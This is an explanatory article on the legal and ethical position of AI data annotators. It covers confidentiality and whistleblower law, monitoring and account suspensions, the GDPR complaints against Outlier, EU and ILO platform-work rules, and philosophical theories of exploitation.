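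In Britain, a contract clause is void if it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as a report to the right regulator about a crime or a danger to health. The law protects disclosures to the press only under stricter conditions. The European Union's whistleblower rules cover self-employed people and subcontractors' staff who report breaches in listed areas, including data protection, and they cannot waive those rights.

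Mercy Mutemi, a Kenyan lawyer who has sued Meta on behalf of moderators, told Koebler that Kenyan law does not recognise the kind of confidentiality agreements tech companies use there. She represents one side, and a judge might uphold narrower clauses that protect a client's software or its users' privacy.

These protections mainly cover wrongdoing. Military image analysis is usually legal, so an annotator who objects to it on moral grounds and names the client on social media may well be breaching their contract. The right to report a crime would not have helped Fatma find out what her satellite images were for.

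Even unenforceable clauses frighten workers, who can rarely afford to challenge them in court. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, found that confidentiality agreements routinely keep data workers from reporting harm or seeking a remedy. Speaking out may also put jobs at risk. Kenyan workers described private footage they had labelled from Meta's camera glasses, and their accounts led to inquiries by privacy regulators in Britain and Kenya. Meta then ended its contract with Sama, and mass layoffs followed, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired*. Meta blamed Sama's standards, Sama said it had never heard of any failure, and a workers' organisation called the decision retaliation.

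### A model disclosure notice

The notice below is for an invented project and fits on one page. It should be part of the annotator's contract, because a vendor can change a policy whenever it likes.

| Project Heron | Notice to annotators, 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Task | Outline vehicles, roads and damaged buildings in aerial photographs. |
| Pay | Example Data Ltd pays you $20 an hour, including 15 minutes to read this notice. |
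| Client | An American maker of mapping software. We will tell you its name when the product launches, or on 1 June 2027 if that is sooner. |
| Product | Software that finds storm and earthquake damage. |
| Planned use | Insurance and disaster relief. |
| Possible use | Military and intelligence. The client sells to governments and may offer them this product. |
| Ruled out | Identifying or tracking individual people. |
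| Resale | The client may license the labelled images to others, who must accept the same limits. |
| Your own job | The client wants the software to do most of the outlining that people do on this project. |
| Changes | We will write to you at least 14 days before any military use begins. We will ask for your agreement before using your labels for anything we have ruled out. |
| Withdrawal | We deliver labels every Friday. You can withdraw yours until then, but not afterwards. |
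| Saying no | You can decline or leave at any time without giving a reason. We will pay for all the time you worked, and we will not lower your rating, close your account or offer you less work because of it. |
| Confidentiality | Please keep the images and guidelines private. You can discuss your pay, conditions and the general nature of the work with anyone, and report suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, a lawyer or a union. |
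| Questions | A named project manager, with an email address. You can download this notice and your contract at any time. |

Suppose the teacher in Fresno gets this notice and won't do military work. She has no objection to the planned use, but the row below it doesn't rule out military use. She could reply: "I decline Project Heron because you have not ruled out military use. Please pay me for the 15 minutes I spent reading the notice, and confirm that my account and my access to other projects are unchanged." The vendor owes her $5, and she has a written record of her reason for declining.

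She might instead accept the project as long as its use stays civilian. If the vendor writes in March that an air force wants to buy the software, she has 14 days to stop. By then she may have worked 60 hours and earned $1,200. She keeps the money, but the labels from those hours are already in the product. If she objects to contributing to military use even indirectly, she has to refuse the project at the start.

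If the vendor closes her account the next day, the notice and her message are good evidence that it broke its promise. She would find it much harder to prove that she was getting fewer offers because she had refused, since only the vendor can see how it distributes the work.

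## Rejection, monitoring and account suspension

A vendor's standard terms usually let it close an annotator's account, and often let it reject work without paying, change rates and record the annotator's screen. Vendors need some of these powers because some annotators cheat, but the vendor also decides whether it has used them fairly. European law gives annotators several ways to see and challenge such decisions. The newest of these rules should have applied across the EU from 2 December 2026, but most member states missed the deadline.

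### Rejected work and changing rates

Refusing to pay for bad work protects a vendor against annotators who click at random or paste in a chatbot's answers. Otherwise, the vendor would pay once for the bad labels and again for someone to redo them.

The usual checks also penalize careful annotators. Some projects give the same question to three annotators and reject the answer that differs. If two of them miss the sarcasm in a post, the one who noticed it loses her pay. Other projects mix in questions with known answers, which works only if the answer key is right.

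On Mechanical Turk, a worker whose task was rejected could lose much more than the fee. Many requesters accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95 percent. A worker with 960 approvals out of 1,000 tasks would fall below that rate if requesters rejected her next 11 tasks. At ten cents a task, she would lose $1.10 in pay, as well as access to every requester who used the cut-off.

A fairer clause would require a reason for each rejection, allow one correction and send disputes to a second reviewer. It would also require payment for honest work done under unclear guidelines, since the annotator didn't write them. American employees already have a stronger position, because an employer can dismiss someone for poor work but still owes at least the minimum wage for the hours worked.

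Some contractors have partial protection under state law. In New York, a freelancer with a contract worth $800 or more can claim double damages if the client doesn't pay on time. California has a similar law for certain professional services worth $250 or more, including freelance writing. Once the work has begun, the client can't require the freelancer to accept less than the agreed fee in exchange for being paid on time. Neither law obliges a client to pay for work that breaches the contract, so a freelancer's protection still depends on how the contract defines acceptable work.

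Vendors have understandable reasons to change rates, such as a client cutting its price or a task turning out to be easier than expected. A lower rate for future tasks is usually lawful, because annotators can refuse the tasks. A cut made after someone has started is much harder to defend. Steve McKinney alleged in a lawsuit against Scale that the company recruited people at $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce their pay, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025).

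In *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026), Outlier workers in Europe describe a related rule to researchers. Tasks usually had a limit of around 20 minutes, and anyone who went over it got half pay. On a $10 task, someone who finished in 20 minutes would earn $30 an hour, while someone who took 21 minutes would earn $14.29. An annotator who doubts her answer at minute 19 is therefore better off submitting it anyway, which is bad for the client too. Paying for the actual time up to a ceiling, with a way to request more, would control costs without this sudden drop in pay.

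### Screen recording and identity checks

A vendor that pays remote annotators by the hour cannot directly see whether they are working. Its clients also want to know that nobody is pasting confidential prompts into a rival's chatbot. Screen recording helps with both problems, but it can also capture a lot of activity unrelated to either.

*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes in detail Outlier's separate notice on monitoring, dated 19 August 2026. On monitored projects, Scale can capture the screen about once a minute and sometimes record video. Eight hours of work would produce about 480 images, which can include other tabs, notifications and information about third parties, such as a message from a relative. Scale can withhold pay or suspend the account based on an automated detection, in severe cases after a single capture.

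Scale deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and can keep video for 90 days, with some exceptions. Quick deletion is good for privacy, but if an annotator learns on day ten that the vendor suspects her, the images that would have cleared her may be gone. She should immediately ask the vendor to preserve everything from the session. She can also reduce the risk beforehand by working in a separate browser profile with notifications off.

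British law allows companies to monitor workers if they weigh their own interests against the workers' rights. Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, warns in *Data protection and monitoring workers* that people are likely to expect much more privacy at home. Taking a screenshot every minute is easier to justify when annotators work with an unreleased model than when they label photographs of bicycles.

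Identity checks exist because people sell accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training. One advert promised more than $1,000 a week and offered profiles and proxies, which disguise a user's location. A client paying for a German lawyer's judgement could get someone else's. A single check at sign-up wouldn't prevent this, because the account holder could pass it and then sell the account.

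Repeated face checks sometimes fail to recognise the right person. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a courier for Uber Eats in Britain, lost access to his account after failed checks. He argued that the face-recognition software discriminated against him as a Black man, and Uber settled the case in 2024. A vendor can limit this risk by having staff check the annotator's identity on a video call before it blocks the account.

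### Losing an account

A vendor that closes an account quickly can stop a fraud or a leak before it spreads, but it often does so while it still owes the annotator money. An Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that he compared chatbot answers for about five hours a day over three days. While he was waiting for his pay of roughly $20 to $30, he was told by email that he had breached a policy and that his account was suspended. He got no proper response to his questions and was never paid.

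Even an accurate detector will flag many innocent people if cheating is rare. Suppose 200 of a vendor's 10,000 annotators cheat. The detector catches 95 percent of them, or 190 people, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest ones, or 196. Just over half of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. A person should therefore look at the evidence before the vendor closes an account.

Nearly a third of the platform workers Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The survey was not specifically about annotators, whose work leaves different evidence, so the rate for them could be higher or lower.

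If client data is at risk, a vendor may have to suspend an annotator before investigating. It should still tell her what she is accused of, let her reply, and set a date for the decision. It has no good reason to withhold pay for undisputed work that it has already accepted.

### Arbitration and class-action waivers

Many American contracts require annotators to take disputes to arbitration, a private hearing whose outcome is very hard to appeal. A class-action waiver limits each person to bringing their own claim. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that employers can generally enforce the two together, even against wage claims.

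The class-action waiver is usually worth more to the vendor than the arbitration requirement. Suppose a vendor underpays 10,000 people by $800 each. In a class action, the workers could claim $8 million. If each has to proceed alone, few will find a lawyer for an $800 case, and if 50 go ahead, they can win only $40,000 in total.

Requiring individual arbitration can become expensive for a company if enough people file claims. In 2020 a federal judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, as its own contract required, which meant about $9.5 million in filing fees before any hearing. Companies have since rewritten their terms to group such claims or slow them down. Arbitration can also benefit annotators because it can be quicker than court, and California requires employers to pay the costs unique to it.

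An arbitration clause doesn't stop an annotator from complaining to a labour agency, and a public authority that never signed the contract can still sue, as San Francisco did with a staffing app. In Britain, a contract can't stop a worker from taking a minimum wage claim to an employment tribunal. In 2020, Canada's Supreme Court refused to enforce an Uber clause under which a driver in Ontario had to pay about US$14,500 to start arbitration in the Netherlands.

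Some agreements let people opt out of arbitration within a short period, often 30 days after signing. An annotator who wants to keep the right to sue should look for that deadline first.

Good records help in all these disputes, but a screenshot of a client's prompt may breach the confidentiality agreement. The records below don't require any client material. An annotator should keep them outside the platform, because a suspension can cut off access to messages and payment history.

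| Term | What to record | How it can help |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Task number, time spent, version of the guidelines, reason given | Reveals a pattern, or a change in the guidelines after the work |
| Rate change | The rate on accepting the task, with date and time | Proves that a cut came after the work began |
| Screen recording | The notice in force, when recording was on, any warnings | Identifies which captures to request before the vendor deletes them |
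| Identity check | Date and result of each check, what she submitted, who ran it | Supports a discrimination claim or a request to delete the data |
| Deactivation | Money owed, the suspension message, every appeal and reply | Separates unpaid earnings from the alleged misconduct |
| Arbitration | The version of the terms accepted, and proof of any opt-out | Establishes which rules bind her |

### The complaints against Outlier

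European regulators now have to decide how much of this monitoring is legal. On 27 October 2026 the Vienna privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier, announcing them in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. The complaints rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which also applies to foreign companies that monitor people in the EU.

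Each complaint is on behalf of one Outlier worker. Two went to the regulator in Austria and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that no single national authority takes the lead because Scale has no main establishment in the EU. The regulators could therefore reach different conclusions.

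The technical evidence comes from the research group DiPLab and Reversing.Works, a collective that analyses software for workers' organisations. Their report of 15 October also draws on 35 interviews. Ciraolo writes that they counted 16 tracking tools, while the complaints refer to as many as 19.

A tracker is another company's code on a web page. When someone opens the page or clicks on it, the browser sends that company a message, which may include an IP address, an identifier and details of the page. A network capture (a log of these messages) from a Dutch worker's session on 22 May 2026 showed connections to trackers associated with seven services, including LinkedIn, Google and Fullstory, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

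The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input and sent data every few seconds. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) reports that DiPLab found the resulting file could be turned into a replay of the whole session. Tools of this kind can rebuild what the person saw without filming the screen, by recording changes to the page and the position of the cursor.

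A network capture is strong evidence of where a browser sent data, and other researchers can repeat the test, but it can't show what LinkedIn or TikTok did with the data afterwards. A few captured sessions also can't establish what happened to all of Outlier's more than 900,000 freelancers. The researchers found that some data went to AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. This may only be because Outlier uses those companies' models to run parts of the platform, but its workers should be able to find out whether that is the reason.

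The complaints also cover Outlier's biometric checks. Workers have to send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company, and noyb alleges that Outlier repeats the checks without explaining why. Popular AI reports that Outlier's privacy policy allows Scale to keep verification data for up to two years after a person's last interaction with the platform.

Four of the workers had asked Scale for their personal data and, according to noyb, received no answer. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to reply, or up to three for complex requests. This should be the easiest allegation to decide, because a regulator needs little more than the dated request and any reply.

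Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices and that contributors must consent to them. According to Scale, the tools prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and ensure accurate pay, and contributors turn on the screen recorder themselves. It also denied selling contributors' personal data or using it to train customers' models.

Scale is partly right about disclosure, since its March 2026 privacy policy covers facial measurements, tracking pixels and the sharing of personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing. Scale also states that its screen recorder can't log keystrokes that don't appear on the screen. This doesn't contradict the French complaint, because Fullstory is a separate tool.

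No regulator has ruled on the complaints. The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Workers would receive none of it, though they could claim compensation separately. noyb has also asked the regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks, which may matter more than a fine to people who depend on the platform.

### Why consent is hard to rely on

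Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific and informed, and a person must be able to withdraw it at any time. Regulators are sceptical of consent at work because a person who would lose income by refusing isn't really free to refuse. In 2024 Britain's data protection regulator, applying very similar rules, ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. The company had not offered them a clear alternative.

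Popular AI points out that Scale's notice relies on legitimate interests under the GDPR for screen monitoring, rather than consent, despite the company's public emphasis on agreement. Contributors who refuse the recording can stay on Outlier and do unmonitored projects, but can't start or continue a paid session on a monitored one. How fair this choice is depends on how much unmonitored work there is in the annotator's field.

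A company that relies on legitimate interests must have a real purpose, collect no more data than that purpose requires, and weigh its interests against those of the person affected. Occasional screenshots on a well-paid confidential project might pass this test. An advertising pixel almost certainly wouldn't, because sending details of an annotator's session to LinkedIn neither prevents fraud nor helps to calculate her pay. A separate EU rule requires consent for trackers that aren't strictly necessary for the service. Outlier could avoid the problem by switching off advertising trackers when annotators log in.

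The GDPR has stricter rules for face scans. It bans the use of biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, and for a vendor that exception is usually explicit consent. Consent could be valid if an annotator could show her passport to a member of staff on a video call instead of scanning her face, with no loss of pay and no long wait.

Access requests can help annotators challenge rejections as well as monitoring. In *Nowak* (2017), the European Court of Justice held that an exam candidate's written answers, and the examiner's comments on them, were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, an annotator could probably request a reviewer's comments on an example answer she wrote. The vendor could remove trade secrets and other people's data from the copy, and her right to it wouldn't make her the owner of the answer.

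These rights may weaken. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* argues that the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU digital law, would make data protection "flexible and optional in practice".

### The Mercor breach

Information that a vendor collects to verify and monitor people can also be stolen. Attackers breached Mercor in March 2026 through LiteLLM, open-source software that lets a company use many AI models through one interface. Mercor was reportedly one of thousands of companies affected. The attackers took sensitive personal information, according to a court document cited in SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*.

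According to SC Media, the plaintiffs in the class actions that followed accuse Mercor of negligence, invasion of privacy, breach of an implied contract and unfair competition under California law. They want compensation for the cost of detecting and recovering from identity theft, and court orders against Mercor. The contractors among them don't need to prove they were employees, since a company can be liable for handling anyone's data carelessly.

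The contractors have to prove harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm alone isn't enough to claim damages in federal court. Someone who paid to repair her credit record therefore has a much better case than someone who is only worried. The contractors say that 100 or more people were affected, but that figure probably comes from the minimum for bringing many class actions in federal court, not from an estimate of the damage.

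An annotator whose face data is stolen can't replace it as she could a password. A vendor can reduce the danger by deleting identity documents soon after each check and keeping only the result. It could also delete screenshots once it has approved the hours. Annotators can't force most American vendors to do this, but they can keep a list of what they have submitted so that they know what to protect after a breach.

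### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 with delivery riders and drivers in mind, but it also covers online work such as annotation. If the facts indicate that a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Each country applies its own definition of employment, taking account of EU case law.

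For an Outlier annotator in Milan, the time limits, screen recording and automated distribution of tasks would be good evidence of control. Scale could reply that she chooses her hours and projects. If her contract began before 2 December 2026, the presumption of employment would apply only from that date, so it would not help her recover earlier wages.

Most of the directive's rules on automated management also protect self-employed people. This matters to experts who prefer to remain contractors and to anyone who doesn't want to spend years in court over their employment status.

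| Rule | Employees | Self-employed annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of employment | Already have the status | Yes, if the platform controls their work |
| Information about automated monitoring and decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on processing data about emotional or psychological state | Yes | Yes |
| Human decision on suspending or closing an account, with written reasons and a right to review | Yes | Yes |
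| Private channel to contact other workers | Yes | Yes |
| Health and safety duties, including for stress | Yes | No |
| Consultation of workers' representatives before changes to the system | Yes | No |

If the Outlier worker in India had lived in an EU country with the rules in force, a person would have had to decide on his suspension, and the platform would have had to give him written reasons and answer his request for a review within two weeks. But the directive applies only to work in the EU, so it doesn't protect an annotator in Nairobi who works for a European vendor.

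It bans platforms from identifying someone by searching a database of faces, but not from comparing a selfie with that person's own identity card, as vendors typically do.

The GDPR already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The directive adds more specific duties and deadlines, which should make it easier for an individual annotator to challenge a suspension without waiting for a regulator.

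Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia were ready to apply the directive by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the status of platform workers. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by 1 December. Of the four countries where noyb filed its complaints, only Italy met the deadline.

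The delay matters because a person generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. An annotator in Berlin has to rely on existing German law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. The European Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to court, which can fine them, but the money doesn't go to the workers.

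### ILO Convention 193

In June 2026, the International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy*. It covers both online and local work. Article 1 defines a platform worker as anyone who works for payment through a platform, whatever their employment status. The treaty therefore covers Outlier contractors but not volunteers.

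The Convention's definition of a platform requires "automated decision-making systems", so an office in Nairobi where supervisors hand out all the work might not qualify. However, the Convention covers subcontractors that stand between a platform and its workers. Countries may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if they face substantial problems and consult both sides first.

Article 9 requires countries to classify workers correctly, based mainly on how they actually work and are paid. It doesn't presume that they are employees. Article 10 guarantees all workers full and timely payment of what the law or their contract entitles them to. Employees must also receive at least the minimum wage, if their country has one, but governments need only consider extending this to the self-employed.

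Several articles would help annotators with the terms that govern their daily work:

- **Pay (Article 11):** accurate, understandable information about earnings and deductions.
- **Automated systems (Article 13):** notice, before the work starts, of systems that monitor or evaluate people or make decisions about their work, and of the effects on conditions and access to work.
- **Decisions (Article 15):** on request, a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm the worker, and a review, as appropriate, of withheld pay or a closed account.
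- **Personal data (Article 16):** use only for the legitimate purpose of collection, with rights to see, correct and delete the data.
- **Terms (Article 18):** timely and verifiable information about the conditions of the work.

These guarantees are weaker than the EU's. The Convention provides for "appropriate human involvement" in explaining and reviewing automated decisions, whereas the directive requires a human to make the suspension decision itself. Article 17 of the Convention prohibits deactivation on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds, but not for trivial reasons. Article 21 provides for easy access to fair dispute resolution but doesn't mention arbitration or class actions.

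The Convention is not yet in force. It will take effect 12 months after two countries have registered their ratifications, in June 2027 at the earliest, and will bind only countries that ratify it. The United States has ratified very few ILO conventions, so this one will probably do little for annotators there.

The Convention does not entitle annotators to know the end use of their work. Article 13 covers the software that manages them, and Article 18 their own conditions. If Kenya ratified the Convention, a transcriber like Ismail could find out how a platform scored his work and why it closed his account, but not whether an army had bought the transcripts. People who record their voices could learn slightly more, because Article 16 treats a voice as personal data, but a vendor could still state the purpose as broadly as "improving speech technology".

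The Convention doesn't give annotators any right in the work they produce either. It doesn't mention copyright, credit or a share of later sales, and doesn't make the transfer of rights depend on payment, so a requester could still keep the rights to work it had rejected, as on Mechanical Turk. ILO conventions set only minimum standards, so a country could add both rights in its own law. But Article 24 requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and vendors would probably cite it against any duty to name their clients.

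## Judging whether an arrangement is exploitative

In philosophy, exploiting people usually means taking unfair advantage of them. A vendor can exploit an annotator even if the annotator agreed to the terms, earns a high rate and is better off for having the work. The main theories differ on what makes an advantage unfair, so the same annotator can count as exploited under one and not another.

### Three test cases

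The three annotators below are invented.

**The crowd worker** labels images in a town where she can find no other paid work. Counting all her hours, she earns $1.50 an hour but needs $2.50 an hour to cover food, rent and other basic needs. The vendor sells each hour of her labels for $6 and has $1 an hour in other costs.

**The physician** earns $150 an hour at a hospital. In the evenings he writes model answers about drug interactions for $200 an hour. He has signed away all rights in them and doesn't know who the client is. The vendor charges the client $300 an hour and has other costs of $60 an hour.

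**The volunteer** is a retired nurse with a good pension. She spends five hours a week marking suspicious moles in photographs for a company that sells a diagnostic app. She knows the company is profitable, and she neither gets nor expects pay. Her work saves the company $10 an hour. Whether wage law allows a company to accept such work is a separate question.

### Unfair advantage

Alan Wertheimer's 1996 book *Exploitation* shaped much of the modern debate. An early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Exploitation* follows it closely and gives the example of a hardware store that raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after a blizzard. A customer who badly needs a shovel still gains by buying one for $30. If the store exploits her, it does so by charging more than a fair price.

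Wertheimer's standard for a fair price is the one that well-informed people under no special pressure would agree on in a competitive market. Comparing the two sides' gains doesn't show whether a price is fair, because a surgeon who overcharges for a life-saving operation still gains less from it than the patient.

By this standard, whether the crowd worker is being exploited depends on why her pay is low. The vendor is exploiting her if she can't tell which tasks pay well or if the vendor has monopsony power, because better information and competition would then push her pay up towards $5. But if a million well-informed people would do the same work for $1.50, that may be the competitive price.

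Snyder (2008), in *Needs Exploitation*, objects that a competitive market can still leave people without a decent minimum, sometimes because of colonial history or unfair trade rules. He adds that asking employers to pay what workers would earn in a just world wouldn't solve this, because no employer could work out that figure.

The physician's pay looks competitive, but he lacks information that a fair market would give him. If he would have asked for $250 an hour had he known the client and the use, the vendor gains $50 an hour from his ignorance. His wealth doesn't affect whether the arrangement is exploitative, since a store can overcharge a customer who is richer than its owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's revised entry *Exploitation* (2001) points out that unequal information isn't always unfair, because universities, for example, earn income by selling what they know.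 But the vendor is withholding a fact about the deal the physician is signing, not selling him its knowledge.

The volunteer chose to give her time, and according to the early entry, it is odd to say that a hospital exploits its volunteers merely because it doesn't pay them. The judgment would change if the company had let her believe it was a charity.

### Surplus labour

Karl Marx argued that workers who own no land, machines or other means of production have to sell their labour to people who do. Their wage covers roughly what it costs to keep them alive and working. They produce value equal to that wage in part of the working day, and in the rest they produce surplus value, which the employer keeps. Marx defined the rate of exploitation as surplus value divided by the value of the labour power that the employer buys.

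Marx measured value in labour time, but a rough calculation in money illustrates his rate of exploitation. After costs other than pay, the crowd worker produces $5 of value an hour and receives $1.50. She therefore works 18 minutes of each hour for herself and 42 for the vendor, a rate of 233 percent. The physician produces $240 and receives $200, so he works 50 minutes for himself and 10 for the vendor, a rate of 20 percent. The volunteer works the whole hour for the company.

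The volunteer gives up the largest share, but she isn't exploited under Marx's theory, because it also requires that workers have no real choice. The crowd worker has no real choice, but the physician could live on his hospital salary and the nurse on her pension.

Most economists have abandoned the labour theory of value behind Marx's calculation, partly because it offers no good way to compare an hour of a physician's work with an hour of drawing boxes. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that the charge of exploitation does not depend on that theory. He reasoned that workers make the products that have value, even if they do not create the value itself, and that the employer keeps part of what those products are worth.

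The element of force is also open to dispute. Governments force workers to pay taxes that support sick people, but few would say that the sick exploit the workers. An employer could also underpay someone whom a welfare state would support if they didn't take the job.

Mainstream economists later proposed a simpler definition, under which an employer exploits workers by paying them less than their work adds to output. Rearranging the monopsony formula for pay gives the underpayment as a share of the wage, where *p* is the value of the work to the buyer, *w* is the wage and *e* is the elasticity of labour supply:

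**(p − w) ÷ w = 1 ÷ e**

At Mechanical Turk's elasticity of about 0.1, the underpayment is ten times the wage, compared with half the wage at an elasticity of 2. The drawback of this definition is that it rules out exploitation in a perfectly competitive market, when people disagree about whether exploitation can occur there.

### Domination

*Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (Vrousalis, 2013) defines exploitation as using another person's vulnerability to enrich oneself. In his example, a passer-by could easily help someone stuck in a pit, but demands a million euros or a signature on a sweatshop contract. Vrousalis considers this exploitation even if the victim got into the pit through free choices, so exploitation doesn't require an earlier injustice.

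Vrousalis doesn't think exploitation requires force. Suppose two people each live decently from their own land, but one plot is far more productive. Its owner invites the other to work on it, pays her a little more than she got from her own, and keeps most of the crop without doing any work. She could refuse and still live decently. Vrousalis still thinks the owner exploits her, because he uses his greater wealth to take the fruits of her labour.

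On this account, the vendor exploits the crowd worker even if $1.50 is the competitive price and no single vendor controls her. Vrousalis compares employers to three weak thugs who can rob a man only as a group, so the one who takes the money is still using the power of all three.

The account probably covers the physician too. Vrousalis derives economic power from differences in wealth and accepts that very rich capitalists can exploit merely rich ones. The vendor is presumably much wealthier than the physician and keeps $40 of what he produces each hour. The volunteer's work is a gift, and Vrousalis doesn't count gifts as exploitation as long as they are given freely.

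The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that using someone's vulnerability isn't wrong unless the terms are also unfair. A shop that sells a hungry customer a sandwich at the normal price profits from her hunger but does nothing wrong. Vrousalis (2016) replies that Arneson's view misses real cases and reduces exploitation to unfairness. Arneson's objection seems right about the physician, who has a good alternative and gets most of what his work brings in. It is less persuasive about the crowd worker, who has to accept whatever the vendor offers.

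### Respect and need

Sample argues in *Exploitation* that exploitation is wrong because it degrades people, which can happen even when both sides agree. She describes three ways of failing to respect a person: neglecting what they need for their wellbeing, taking advantage of an injustice, and treating a part of them that shouldn't be for sale as a commodity. The third might apply to paid romantic chat under invented profiles, but Sample concedes that it isn't enough on its own to make an arrangement exploitative.

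Snyder bases his account on need. Everyone has a general duty to help people who lack the basics, and can normally choose whom to help. Hiring someone turns this into a duty to that particular person. The employer must give up as much of its gain as is reasonable until the worker reaches a decent minimum.

Snyder limits the duty in several ways. An employer owes more to a full-time worker who depends on the job than to a neighbour's child who washes the car once. Owners may keep enough for a flourishing life, but not for luxuries while their workers lack necessities. They also don't have to bankrupt the business. In his example, Debbie makes cheap widgets on such thin margins that any pay rise would close her factory. She isn't exploiting her staff, but she should look for cheaper ways to help them, such as subsidised meals, and support rules that would bind her competitors too.

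The vendor could pay the crowd worker $2.50 an hour and still have $2.50 left, so on Snyder's account it probably exploits her if she depends on the job. If its margin were ten cents, it would be in Debbie's position. The same reasoning would then apply to the client, which may be able to pay much more.

The physician and the volunteer can both meet their basic needs, so under Snyder's theory neither case is exploitation. The revised Stanford entry criticises this kind of result because one rich person can still cheat another over the price of a yacht.

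### Where the verdicts differ

| Account | Crowd worker | Physician | Volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wertheimer | Yes, if competition or better information would raise her pay | Only if he would have asked for more had he known the client and use | No, if the company is honest with her |
| Marx | Yes | No; he doesn't need the work | No; she doesn't need the work |
| Vrousalis | Yes | Probably, because the vendor is much wealthier | No; her work is a gift |
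| Sample | Yes; the vendor neglects her needs | Probably not | Probably not |
| Snyder | Yes, if she depends on the job and the vendor can afford to pay more | No | No |

The case against the crowd worker's vendor is strong because it doesn't depend on any one theory of exploitation. It would be weaker if the worker had a decent job to go back to and the vendor barely broke even.

Whether the physician is being exploited depends on what the vendor is hiding. If the client is a hospital chain and he would have worked for $200 even knowing that, the arrangement is still exploitative only on Vrousalis's account. If the client is building a system to deny insurance claims and he would have refused at any price had he known, the vendor got his work by keeping him ignorant.

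The volunteer's case changes if she is an unemployed graduate who labels moles because the company hints at paid jobs later. She would then be working for a reward that might never come, and the company would be profiting from her need for a job.

No single account is enough to judge a real arrangement. Wertheimer's is the most useful for finding hidden information and weak competition, and Snyder's is the most useful for deciding whether somebody in the chain can afford to pay more.

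### The non-worseness claim

The crowd worker's vendor has a strong reply to all of these theories. It had no duty to hire her, and the work pays her $1.50 an hour when she would otherwise earn nothing. The vendor can argue that if it would have been permissible to ignore her, it cannot be wrong to make her better off.

According to what philosophers call the non-worseness claim, a deal can't be morally worse than no deal if both sides consent and gain, nobody else suffers, and the stronger side was free to refuse. Wertheimer formulated the claim but rejected it. Matt Zwolinski has used it to defend sweatshops, arguing that it would be odd to blame a company more for helping some poor people than for helping none.

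Snyder describes a hypothetical case that is awkward for critics of low pay. Sam plans to open a factory in a poor country and pay the local market wage. His neighbours threaten to boycott him as an exploiter, so he invests at home instead. He earns less, the workers get no jobs, and nobody criticises him. Bleeding Heart Libertarians raises a similar objection to Snyder's own theory. If hiring people creates a duty to pay them more, a company can avoid the duty by not hiring them.

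One reply is that the vendor has left out an option. The early Stanford entry lists three outcomes for the shovel: a sale at $30, a sale at $15 and no sale. The customer is better off paying $30 than going without, but worse off than if she had paid $15. The crowd worker can likewise complain that the vendor could have paid her $2.50. This shows that the low wage is bad for somebody, but not yet that paying it is worse than not hiring her.

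Snyder answers that relationships create new duties. He writes that it can be better to stay on the couch than to manipulate a friend into doing something that will benefit the friend. The comparison is imperfect because manipulation, unlike a low but honest offer, undermines a person's choice. Benjamin Powell and Zwolinski add that a worker can waive the duty if they prefer a job without it to no job. But a vendor with enough power to impose low pay can also impose the waiver. The US Supreme Court gave a similar reason in the *Alamo* case for not letting workers sign away wage protection.

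Snyder also questions whether the person who hires nobody is innocent. He imagines three employers who could all afford a living wage. Samir pays it, Ricardo pays the lower market rate, and Quinton invests elsewhere, partly because he dislikes people of another skin colour. Only Ricardo exploits anyone, but Quinton's attitude may well be worse. By this reasoning, an AI laboratory that avoids poor countries only to protect its reputation deserves little credit. The reply is a fair criticism of employers like Quinton, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with Ricardo's wages.

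Faraci's *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* probably gives the best reply. It separates whether the employer acts wrongly from whether outsiders should interfere. An outsider may only be able to leave the job alone or cause its loss, and should then probably leave it alone. But the employer can also pay fairly, so it may be acting wrongly even when nobody else should stop it.

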